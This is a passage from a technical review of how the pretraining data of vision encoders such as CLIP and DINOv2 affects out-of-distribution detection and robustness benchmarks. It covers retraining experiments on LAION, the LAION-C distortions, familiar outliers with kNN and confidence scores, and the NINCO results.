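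The outliers with the best control over style may also be among those most exposed to pretraining, although Rozumnyi and colleagues do not draw this inference. A copy of an outlier in the pretraining data could be especially useful to an image-text model, because the page where the annotators found the object's correct name may have supplied that name as a caption. DINOv2, by contrast, learned without captions, and the removal step should have deleted most near-copies of these outliers from its web pool, because the ImageNet-1k validation set was one of its benchmarks. Even when a recent search finds an exact match, the page may not have existed at the time of an earlier crawl.

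New photographs cannot appear in an older dataset, but they would come from newer cameras and different websites, and a detector might respond to those differences instead of the unfamiliar object. One way to limit this is to photograph known classes at the same time, in the same places and with the same cameras, and use those photographs as the in-distribution test images. Any difference in scores would then be easier to attribute to the objects.

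### Remedies

For anyone with the pretraining data, the easiest remedy is to report scores separately for overlapping and clean images, as CLIP's audit did. This needs no retraining and works for test sets that did not exist when training began. An OOD detector can be evaluated the same way, by setting one threshold on the ID images and calculating FPR@95 separately for overlapping and clean outliers. A control encoder that never saw the overlapping images can help account for the difference in difficulty between the two groups. If the main encoder's error rate is 5 points lower on the overlapping outliers than on the clean ones, and the control's is 4 points lower, overlap can account for only about 1 point of the difference.

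The main limit on such a split is the number of overlapping images. At CLIP's median overlap rate of 2.2%, about 14 of the 655 outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k would overlap, and the standard error of their FPR@95 could reach 13 points. NINCO would have about 129 overlapping images, with a standard error of up to 4.4 points. A split can reveal only a large effect of overlap on sets of this size.

Removing copies before training avoids having to compare two unlike groups of test images, because every test image is then clean except those whose copies the detector missed. But developers have to know the test sets in advance. Radford and colleagues measured overlap instead because each new test set would otherwise require either an expensive retraining or accepting a score that copies may have raised by an unknown amount. They cite an earlier study that tried both approaches and found similar results.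 This is reassuring for accuracy on ordinary test sets, where copies are few, but it does not cover class overlap.

If a test set's photographs were all taken after the encoder's cutoff date, they can't be copies of pretraining images, so no search is needed. Upload dates are not enough, because a recent upload may be an old picture. ObjectNet was safe for CLIP because its images were newer than CLIP's data, but they are now public, and the training data of a later encoder may include them. New photographs can still share classes or styles with the pretraining data.

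A private test set can stay useful longer because its images never reach the web. The images must be private as well as the labels, since self-supervised pretraining does not need labels. A host has to keep the whole set and run the encoders on it, because sending the images to a developer's server could expose them. Outsiders could not then inspect the images for ID contamination, but the host could reduce this problem by having independent inspectors check the set and publish the contaminated share.

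None of these four remedies removes class overlap. When the seed datasets are public, researchers can at least look up each OOD class in their class lists and report detection scores separately for listed and unlisted classes. This check is only partial, because web images retrieved for one class may show another, and listed classes may be easier or harder to detect for other reasons. To isolate the effect of class overlap, researchers have to change the pretraining data and retrain the encoder.

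## Retraining and new-distortion experiments on overlap and accuracy

In an overlap audit, the overlapping and clean test images may differ in difficulty. Retraining avoids this problem because it keeps the same test images and changes only the pretraining data. The experiments so far measure how accurately a model classifies known objects under covariate shift. Most use CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

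### Removing the closest matches

CLIP classifies sketches far better than networks trained on ImageNet do. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether this is because LAION contains images very similar to the test images. They first removed duplicates within LAION, leaving about 200 million images. They measured the similarity s of two images as the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

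CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose with an image's similarity to its closest match in LAION. It correctly classified 35% of the images whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and 69% of those with a near-copy. But a sketch drawn in a common way may be both easy to recognise and likely to have a close match, so this correlation, like an audit, doesn't show that close matches caused the higher accuracy.

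For the retraining experiment, the researchers used ImageNet's own training images as the standard. For each test image tᵢ, they found the highest similarity to any of these images:

sᵢ = max s(tᵢ, x), over all ImageNet training images x

They then removed every LAION image whose similarity to tᵢ was greater than sᵢ. For example, if the closest ImageNet training image to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.60, a LAION image at 0.61 would be removed, but one at 0.59 could stay. The paper calls the full set of values sᵢ the "similarity gap". The researchers also added the ImageNet training images to LAION, so that each test image's nearest match was equally close in both training sets.

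They trained a new CLIP model for each of the six test sets, after removing that set's matches from the training data. They trained another after removing the matches for all six sets, 12.4 million images in total.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | After removing its matches | After removing all six sets' matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
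| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |

Removing a set's own matches had a clear effect only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The changes on the other four sets were too small to interpret. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 1.3 points when the researchers removed the matches for ImageNetV2, which suggests that training runs can differ by about a point by chance.

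A network trained on ImageNet with the same validation accuracy as CLIP would be expected to reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing the closest matches reduced CLIP's lead over that level from about 36 points to 31, so those matches account for roughly 15% of its advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that high similarity contributes to CLIP's performance but cannot explain most of it.

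However, the procedure equalises only how close the nearest match is, not how many fairly close matches there are. After the removal, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to some ImageNet-Sketch image was more than 90% of the limit, 68 times as many as the 131,000 in ImageNet's training set. The paper's text gives a ratio of between 5 and 20 across the test sets. The result therefore shows that CLIP can do without the closest matches, but leaves open whether it needs sketches.

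### Removing a whole style

In a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues from the same group separated photographs from "renditions" in LAION, such as drawings and paintings with flat or simplified textures. One annotator labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and the team trained classifiers on 13,000 of them to sort the rest of LAION. They set thresholds so that 98% of the validation images selected for a category belonged to it. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions, and left most of LAION in neither set.

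The team used the same classifiers to remove misplaced pictures from the test sets, such as the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R. They then trained CLIP from scratch on four collections of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
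| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest photographs | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. The amount of data cannot explain the difference, since all four collections were the same size. On most rendition sets, a model trained only on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. This ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

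The two studies' results are consistent because the 2023 procedure left most of the renditions in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the training set after removing the matches for all six sets, and found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. That is about 12 million images, down from about 16 million before the removal. The procedure removed the sketches most like the test images, but CLIP could still learn from millions of other renditions.

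The 2024 paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 paper. The result does undermine the earlier suggestion that CLIP's accuracy on sketches came from general features learned from a large and varied dataset. But the measured effect of removing close matches remains valid, and the 2023 paper stated that it did not measure performance on a style the model had never seen. Together, the studies suggest that having seen a style matters much more than having seen close matches to the test images.

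Training on photographs also improved accuracy on renditions to some extent. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. This may be why removing 12 million images made so little difference in 2023. The remaining renditions may have been enough to connect the style with objects that CLIP had learned to recognize from photographs.

The 2024 experiment did not control which objects the images showed. If LAION-Rendition contains many drawings of the tested classes, its benefit could come from training on drawings of those classes, on drawings in general, or both.

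### Sketches of other objects

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP on much smaller datasets in which they chose the styles and the objects in each style. They used DomainNet, a dataset of objects shown in several styles, and kept the training sets similar in size. They tested all the models in the table on the same classes of sketch.

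| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside DomainNet instead | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy by about 11 points. Adding sketches of unrelated objects raised it by about 7 more, and adding sketches of the tested classes gave the best result. CLIP can therefore transfer some knowledge between styles and between objects, but examples of the exact combination of style and object still help.

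The model may have learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen as sketches, which could explain the slight fall in the third row. For example, if it had seen sketches of cats but never of dogs, it could call a sketched dog a cat, because it chose among all DomainNet classes during the test. Sketches of objects outside DomainNet could not cause this mistake, because those objects were not possible answers. Partial overlap can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it. The benefit of training on other styles is also limited. Accuracy on Quickdraw, a set of very simple drawings, stayed poor even after training on a wide mix of styles.

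*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) offers another explanation. It reports that the match between an image's embedding and the embedding of its class name predicts accuracy in a new style better than similarity to training images does. Accuracy was nearly perfect on well-matched images and could be almost zero on poorly matched ones. The paper calls these groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", which is misleading because it never checks whether the images were in the pretraining data. CLIP classifies images by this match, so a good match largely means that the pretrained model could already classify the image. The match therefore predicts where a model will succeed without explaining how the model gained that ability.

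### Six distortions made for web-trained models

Removing a style from the training data and retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers can instead test existing models on kinds of images the web is unlikely to contain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer works for this because blur, noise and compression are common in web images. They created six artificial distortions, each at five strengths.

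| Distortion | What it does | Weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured strokes that follow its edges | 224 to 60 vertical sections |
| Glitched | Shifts random rectangles sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 to 20 rectangles |
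| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of cells in a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 levels |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs over the picture | 100 to 1,200 patches |

They applied these to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, producing 131,040 test images. To make human testing practical, they grouped the ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

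Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. They easily found LAION images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions by searching for the corruptions' names and related terms. Models also scored lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Finally, they compared each test set with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings. The FID was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

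The search shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions are not new, but the paper reports no equally thorough search for mosaics or glitch art, both of which people post online. A larger FID means the embeddings differ more overall, which could result from a rare distortion or just a stronger one. The lower scores are the weakest evidence, because the researchers chose distortions on which models performed poorly. They also set the highest strength so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance.

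### People and models on the same distortions

Nineteen students classified the images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. Their practice images had different distortions, so they could not learn the test distortions in advance. The last two columns below give results for a ViT-H, a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION, before and after extra training on images with the six distortions.

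| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
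| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. On average over the six distortions, the top model, EVA-G, scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human observer and 47.0% for the average person. The 55.2% is the average of the six "best person" scores above and probably combines several people, since each participant seems to have seen only two distortions.

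The models' lead comes mainly from the three distortions that change brightness or cover part of the picture. People did better than the models on mosaics, equally well on glitched images, and better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. At the highest strength, stickers hid about 92% of the object, yet some models still answered correctly, probably by using the remaining background. This shows that they can classify the image, but not necessarily that they can recognise the object. The human scores come from a small group at one university, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

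### Whether falling scores reveal earlier exposure

Average model accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed close to or above 60% at every corruption strength, but it fell much more steeply on LAION-C. Web-trained models may have done well on ImageNet-C because their training data included its corruptions. However, their scores would also fall on LAION-C if its distortions were harder or destroyed more of the picture.

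The human results partly support the second explanation. The average person identified fewer than half of the images, even with only 16 broad classes to choose from. A low score on LAION-C therefore does not by itself show that a model depended on earlier exposure. The study did not test the same people on ImageNet-C, so we don't know whether their accuracy would drop as much as the models' did between the two sets. If it would, greater difficulty could explain the models' whole drop.

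After training on more than 336,000 distorted images, the ViT-H gained 43 points of accuracy on stickers and 42 on vertical lines, so the distortions do not destroy all the useful information. But this training was intensive and labelled, and it used the exact distortions and the same 16 classes as the test. An occasional blurred photograph in a web collection would probably have a much smaller effect, so these gains cannot show how much exposure to distortions contributes to ImageNet-C scores.

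Other results are hard to explain if exposure is the main cause. A CLIP model scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, which is supposed to be as unfamiliar as the other distortions. The CLIP model that Wang, Jia and colleagues tested also did worse on ImageNet-C than an ImageNet-trained network, even though CLIP's web data presumably contained far more blur and compression.

How novel a distortion is to a model depends on the training method as well as the training images. Li and colleagues suggest that EVA models cope well with covered objects because their pretraining hid parts of each image. If so, a distortion can be rare on the web and still resemble part of a model's training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a large BEiT v2 model, also pretrained with hidden patches, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

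LAION-C is therefore a useful test of whether models cope with severe, unusual distortions, but it is weak evidence about why they do well on ordinary ones. A direct test would follow the 2024 design and train one model on a web collection without blurred and noisy images and another on a collection of the same size that includes them. If only the second model did well on ImageNet-C, exposure to those images in training would be the likely cause.

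### From accuracy to shift detection

Pretraining on a style may help classification without helping shift detection. Pretraining on sketches, for example, could move the embeddings of a photograph and a sketch of the same object closer together, which would help a classifier but hide the shift from a batch detector. Kempf and colleagues found signs of this, since models that generalised well had more similar internal features across styles.

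Even so, an encoder's embeddings can still reflect style after it has seen drawings in training. One method that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried for sorting LAION used a frozen CLIP encoder and labelled each image as a photograph, a rendition or ambiguous, depending on which group's average embedding was closest. It correctly identified about 80% of the photographs they checked from ImageNet's validation set and 90% of the renditions from ImageNet-Sketch. The encoder had been pretrained on two billion LAION images, which almost certainly included many drawings. A batch test on such embeddings should easily detect a complete change from photographs to sketches, but these results don't show whether an encoder that had never seen drawings would do better or worse.

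It is also unclear how far the results apply to DINOv2 and similar encoders. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect them to hold for other training methods, citing earlier work in which models trained on the same data were similarly robust regardless of method. Kempf and colleagues found that ordinary supervised classifiers also benefited from more styles, though CLIP remained ahead. Neither group tested a frozen encoder trained without text or labels.

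Researchers could answer part of the question without retraining by using the CLIP models from the 2024 study. They could run the same MMD test on embeddings from the model trained only on photographs and from the one trained on a mixture, with photographs as the reference group and a few renditions added to each new batch. The two models differ mainly in whether their training data included renditions, so comparing their detection rates at the same false-alarm rate would show whether training on renditions helps or hinders detection.

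## Detecting outliers of a kind the encoder has already seen

In the retraining experiments, earlier exposure to a style helped a model classify known objects in that style. With unknown objects, exposure could help or hurt. Pretraining on photographs of hourglasses may lead an encoder to place hourglasses apart from the ID classes, which makes them easy to reject. But it may also spread their embeddings so widely that some land where the classifier is confident.

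In an invented example, a classifier separates cats from dogs using embeddings of two numbers, (a, b). Every cat is at (−3, 0) and every dog at (3, 0). The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so its confidence is 95% for both animals.

| Position of the hourglasses | Confidence | Distance to nearest cat or dog |
|---|---|---|
| Together at (0, 5) | 50% | 5.8 |
| Spread from (−4, 5) to (4, 5) | 50% to 98% | 5.0 to 5.8 |
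| Among the cats at (−3, 0) | 95% | 0 |

When the hourglasses are spread out, a detector based on a confidence score accepts some of them, but a kNN detector rejects all of them because it also uses the second number. Neither detector works if the encoder embeds hourglasses among the cats, which might happen if nothing in its training separated the two.

### ImageNet outliers for ImageNet encoders

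In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1k, some with labels and some without. They froze each encoder and trained linear probes on several in-distribution datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (pictures of objects) and Food-101.

Their familiar outliers were held-out ImageNet pictures, mainly from ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet-1k classes. They removed classes that overlapped with the ID set, such as "airliner" and "ambulance" for CIFAR-10. Their unfamiliar outliers came from low-resolution sets such as LSUN, which contains images of scenes. The table gives AUROC for the confidence score with CIFAR-10 as the ID set.

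| Encoder | Pretraining | Probe accuracy | LSUN | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 90.7% | 90.3% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 92.2% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 91.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 87.6% | 69.4% |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 92.5% | 93.1% | 98.2% |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 93.8% | 90.1% | 80.7% |
| ViT-S | DINO | 92.3% | 86.9% | 80.0% |

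MoCo v2 was within 3 points of the supervised ResNet-50 on LSUN but 26 points behind it on ImageNet-30. Probe accuracy does not explain the gap, since BYOL, SwAV and iBOT had more accurate probes than their supervised counterparts. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, DINO beat the supervised ViT by 4 points on LSUN but trailed it by 33 on ImageNet-30. MoCo v2 had an AUROC of 49.2% on ImageNet-30 in the same setting, which is about chance.

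The supervised encoder still performed best with other scores based on the probe. The most successful of these scores was DICE, which discards less important parts of the embedding. On CIFAR-10 it raised SwAV to 98.6% and MoCo v2 to 86.8%, compared with 99.7% for the supervised ResNet-50. The Energy score made MoCo v2 worse, with an AUROC of 34.9% on CIFAR-100.

### Scattered outliers and the kNN remedy

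Miyai and colleagues attribute the results to linear separability, the ability of flat boundaries in the embedding space to divide the classes. Supervised pretraining pulls images of the same class together, so each outlier class forms a compact group that tends to stay outside the regions where the probe is confident. Self-supervised pretraining does not force this grouping, so the outliers scatter and some fall inside those regions.

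The explanation fits the results, but the paper illustrates it with a drawing and does not measure separability. If the explanation is correct, the problem should be smaller for encoders whose embeddings separate classes more cleanly. DINOv2 may be one, since Zhao and colleagues found clearer boundaries between 11 fine-grained categories in its embeddings than in CLIP's.

CLIP had the same weakness as the self-supervised encoders. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, a probe on its ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 61.1% on ImageNet-30. Miyai and colleagues assume that CLIP's 400 million web images cover most kinds of natural photographs, but did not check the pretraining data. If more exposure meant more scattering, OpenCLIP, a version pretrained on about two billion images, should have done worse. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, it did better than CLIP on all five outlier sets, with an AUROC of 73.5% against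 68.0% on ImageNet-30. The two models' data differ in more than size, so this is only weak evidence against exposure as the explanation.

The proposed remedy is to bypass the probe and run kNN on the raw embeddings. The table compares the AUROC of confidence with that of kNN. The outliers are ImageNet-30 images, except for Caltech-101, where they are images from 20 other ImageNet classes.

| ID set | MoCo v2, confidence | MoCo v2, kNN | CLIP, confidence | CLIP, kNN |
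|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 100.0% | 61.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.2% | 100.0% | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Food-101 | 68.7% | 99.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Caltech-101 | 85.4% | 96.4% | 86.4% | 90.4% |

The embeddings therefore held enough information to separate most of these outliers from the ID images, but the probe's outputs lost much of it. The same happens with the spread-out hourglasses in the invented example.

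### Labels, copies and sharpness

Every ImageNet encoder in the study had trained on the outlier classes. The experiment therefore compares ways of training on the same images and does not show how well an encoder detects outliers of a kind it has never seen. The supervised encoders had a further advantage because they had also learned the labels of the outlier classes.

Another test by Miyai and colleagues helps estimate the size of that advantage. It again used CIFAR-10 as the ID set, and the outliers were photographs from versions of iNaturalist and SUN meant to exclude ImageNet-1k classes. The table gives AUROC for confidence.

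| ResNet-50 pretraining | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.8% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| BYOL | 86.0% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| SwAV | 81.1% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

The SUN scenes probably contain some ImageNet objects, as the similar Places pictures do, so iNaturalist gives the cleaner comparison. The supervised encoder led SwAV by 15 points on ImageNet-30 but was level with it on iNaturalist. More than half of that difference came from the supervised encoder, which scored 8.5 points higher on ImageNet-30, whose classes it had been trained to label, than on iNaturalist. SwAV scored 6.4 points lower on ImageNet-30 than on iNaturalist, but BYOL scored 2.4 points higher. MoCo v2 was 13.5 points behind the supervised encoder even on iNaturalist, so about half of its deficit on ImageNet-30 may be unrelated to familiar classes. The sets also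 differ in difficulty, so these comparisons are approximate. They suggest that labels helped the supervised encoder, but they don't suggest that having seen the classes in training consistently harms self-supervised encoders.

The study also does not test memorised copies, because the outliers were held-out pictures of familiar classes, not pretraining images. Miyai and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a malicious user who submits web images that may be exact copies of pretraining images. MoCo v2 learns to tell each training image from all others, so it might treat a copy differently from a new picture of the same kind.

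The kNN results may partly reflect differences in image resolution. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR pictures from 32 pixels wide to 224, which blurred them. The ImageNet outliers are sharp, so a detector could separate the two sets by sharpness alone. When the ID set was CIFAR-10 and the outliers were equally blurred CIFAR-100 pictures, kNN on the four ResNet-50s had AUROCs of only 77% to 84%, below the 85% to 88% for confidence.

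Sharpness cannot explain all of the results, because Food-101 and Caltech-101 are not sets of tiny images. Food-101 covers a narrow subject, which may make other objects easy to reject. The Caltech-101 comparison is probably the most informative, since both datasets show varied objects. In that comparison, kNN improved MoCo v2 by 11 points and the supervised ResNet-50 by 0.4. The benefit of kNN appears real, but an AUROC of 100% is a poor guide to how well it would perform on photographs of similar quality.

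Low resolution also makes it harder to separate familiar outliers from unfamiliar ones. Miyai and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar because of its image quality, but many of its classes resemble ImageNet's. When CIFAR-100 was the ID set, they kept only 13 of the ImageNet-30 classes, mainly to avoid overlap.

A detector that combines the probe's outputs with the embedding can cover both kinds of outlier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, ViM had an AUROC of about 90% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet-30 for all four ResNet-50s. It had the best average of 12 methods.

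Training all the weights on CIFAR-10 almost closed the gap between encoders. On ImageNet-30, confidence then had an AUROC of 97.1% for the supervised ResNet-50 and 93.0% for MoCo v2. Miyai and colleagues think fine-tuning erased information about the familiar outliers. If so, the supervised encoder should have lost the advantage of having been trained on their class labels, but it improved too. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning arranged the embeddings around the ID classes.

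### Evidence from DINOv2 and DINOv3

Results for newer encoders support using kNN instead of confidence for only some outliers. Zhao and colleagues found that kNN clearly beat confidence on four common test sets with frozen DINOv2. On the near misses in Fi-ImageNet-1k, however, kNN was only slightly better than confidence with DINOv2-g and worse with DINOv3-7B.

These results do not separate outliers by whether the pretraining data contained their kind, so they do not repeat the 2023 experiment. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies label-free detectors to frozen embeddings from DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose pretraining sets grew with each generation. These encoders would suit repeating the 2023 experiment, but even using all three could not isolate the effect of seeing a kind of outlier in pretraining, because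 the training methods changed as well.

### Pretraining on ImageNet-21k

In the NINCO study, pretraining on labelled images from ImageNet-21k gave the best detectors. The table shows versions of one architecture, ViT-B, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Each version's FPR@95 is the mean over NINCO's 64 classes with the detector that worked best for that version, so small differences are unreliable.

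| Pretraining | Accuracy | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, DeiT3 training recipe | 86.7% | 47.7% |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 86.2% | 53.7% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 86.6% | 49.1% |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data, then 12,000 ImageNet classes | 87.0% | 39.1% |

The CLIP training datasets are far larger than ImageNet-21k and probably contain most kinds of object in NINCO, but models pretrained on them were worse at detecting outliers. The amount of exposure therefore cannot be the main influence on detection. The training recipe also matters, since DeiT3's error rate was 20 points higher with the same pretraining dataset.

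One possible explanation for the success of ImageNet-21k is that its labels cover the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked all the NINCO classes and found that 55 overlap with an ImageNet-21k class, a few of them only with a very broad one, and nine do not. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, a collection of species chosen for their absence from ImageNet-21k, but ImageNet-21k can still have a label for a broader group and include photographs of the species under it. For example, it has no class for the ruby octopus, but it does have one for "octopus".

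If familiar labels were the main cause, pretraining should help more on the 55 classes than on the nine. The table compares seven architectures with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. Each figure is the reduction in mean FPR@95, in percentage points, calculated from the published rates using the best detector for each model and group.

| Architecture | 9 classes without overlap | 55 classes with overlap |
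|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 24.5 | 30.4 |
| Swin V2 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| BiT | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 17.6 | 7.3 |
| DeiT3, larger images | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| DeiT3, smaller images | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Mean | 19.1 | 18.3 |

The average benefit was almost the same in both groups, consistent with Bitterwolf and colleagues' conclusion that overlap made no substantial difference. This is the most direct evidence available here on familiar labels, but a mean over nine classes is imprecise, and those classes may differ in difficulty from the rest. The encoders were also pretrained with supervision and then fine-tuned, so the result may not hold for frozen self-supervised encoders.

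Pretraining on a class does not guarantee that its images will be detected as outliers either. ImageNet-21k has a "fur seal" class, but the ViT pretrained on it accepted nearly all the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution. Learning to distinguish many similar classes may improve embeddings in general, including for objects outside the 21,000 classes.

*How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) examined 296 vision transformers to separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the training settings. ImageNet-21k pretraining with the Mahalanobis score again did best on NINCO, where its lowest error rates were below 30%. Some of these encoders had rates of about 40% before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, lower than any model in the study that used CLIP or only ImageNet-1k. Fine-tuning always improved them further.

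The same encoders could fail on artificial images such as plain black pictures and noise. Before fine-tuning, they accepted 40% to 90% of the images in NINCO's unit tests. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01 cut that share to nearly zero for most encoders, but with a learning rate of 0.03 it never fell below 30%. The pretraining images were the same in both cases, so a small change in fine-tuning can greatly affect detection.

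Müller and Hein report that embedding-based scores commonly had an FPR@95 above 90% for the CLIP-pretrained models. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CLIP models had an FPR@95 of 53% to 56% with the Mahalanobis score, so the high rates may come from particular fine-tuning settings rather than from CLIP itself. Neither study included an encoder trained without labels or text.

### New to the task or new to the encoder

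Researchers differ on whether a benchmark should test for anything outside the class list or for objects that are new to the whole system. Bitterwolf and colleagues define an outlier only by the absence of ID objects, so an encoder's pretraining doesn't affect what counts as OOD. Miyai and colleagues score by the same rule, but they describe the aim of earlier research as detecting things completely new to the network. They argue that this aim no longer always fits classifiers built on large pretrained encoders.

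Defining outliers as images outside the classifier's list of classes suits most uses. Suppose an app identifies 50 species of edible mushroom and a user photographs a poisonous one. The app should reject the picture even if the encoder's pretraining data contained thousands of photographs of that species. A benchmark without such familiar outliers would miss many of the mistakes the app could make. This definition also lets everyone use the same test set, whereas objects that are new to one encoder may appear in the pretraining data of the next.

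However, a detector that scores well under that rule may still miss something nobody anticipated, such as a new disease on a chest X-ray. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a related concern about using CIFAR-100 as outliers for CIFAR-10. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k do well on this test, but perhaps partly because ImageNet-21k includes many of the CIFAR-100 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against testing such models on ImageNet-O because of the same concern.

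Novelty to the encoder is a poor rule for accepting or rejecting images, because in-distribution images can also be new to it. An encoder pretrained on web photographs may have seen few mammograms, but a mammogram classifier built on it should still accept ordinary ones. Novelty is more useful for reporting error rates separately for familiar and unfamiliar outliers, although few objects may be unfamiliar to an encoder pretrained on a web-scale collection.
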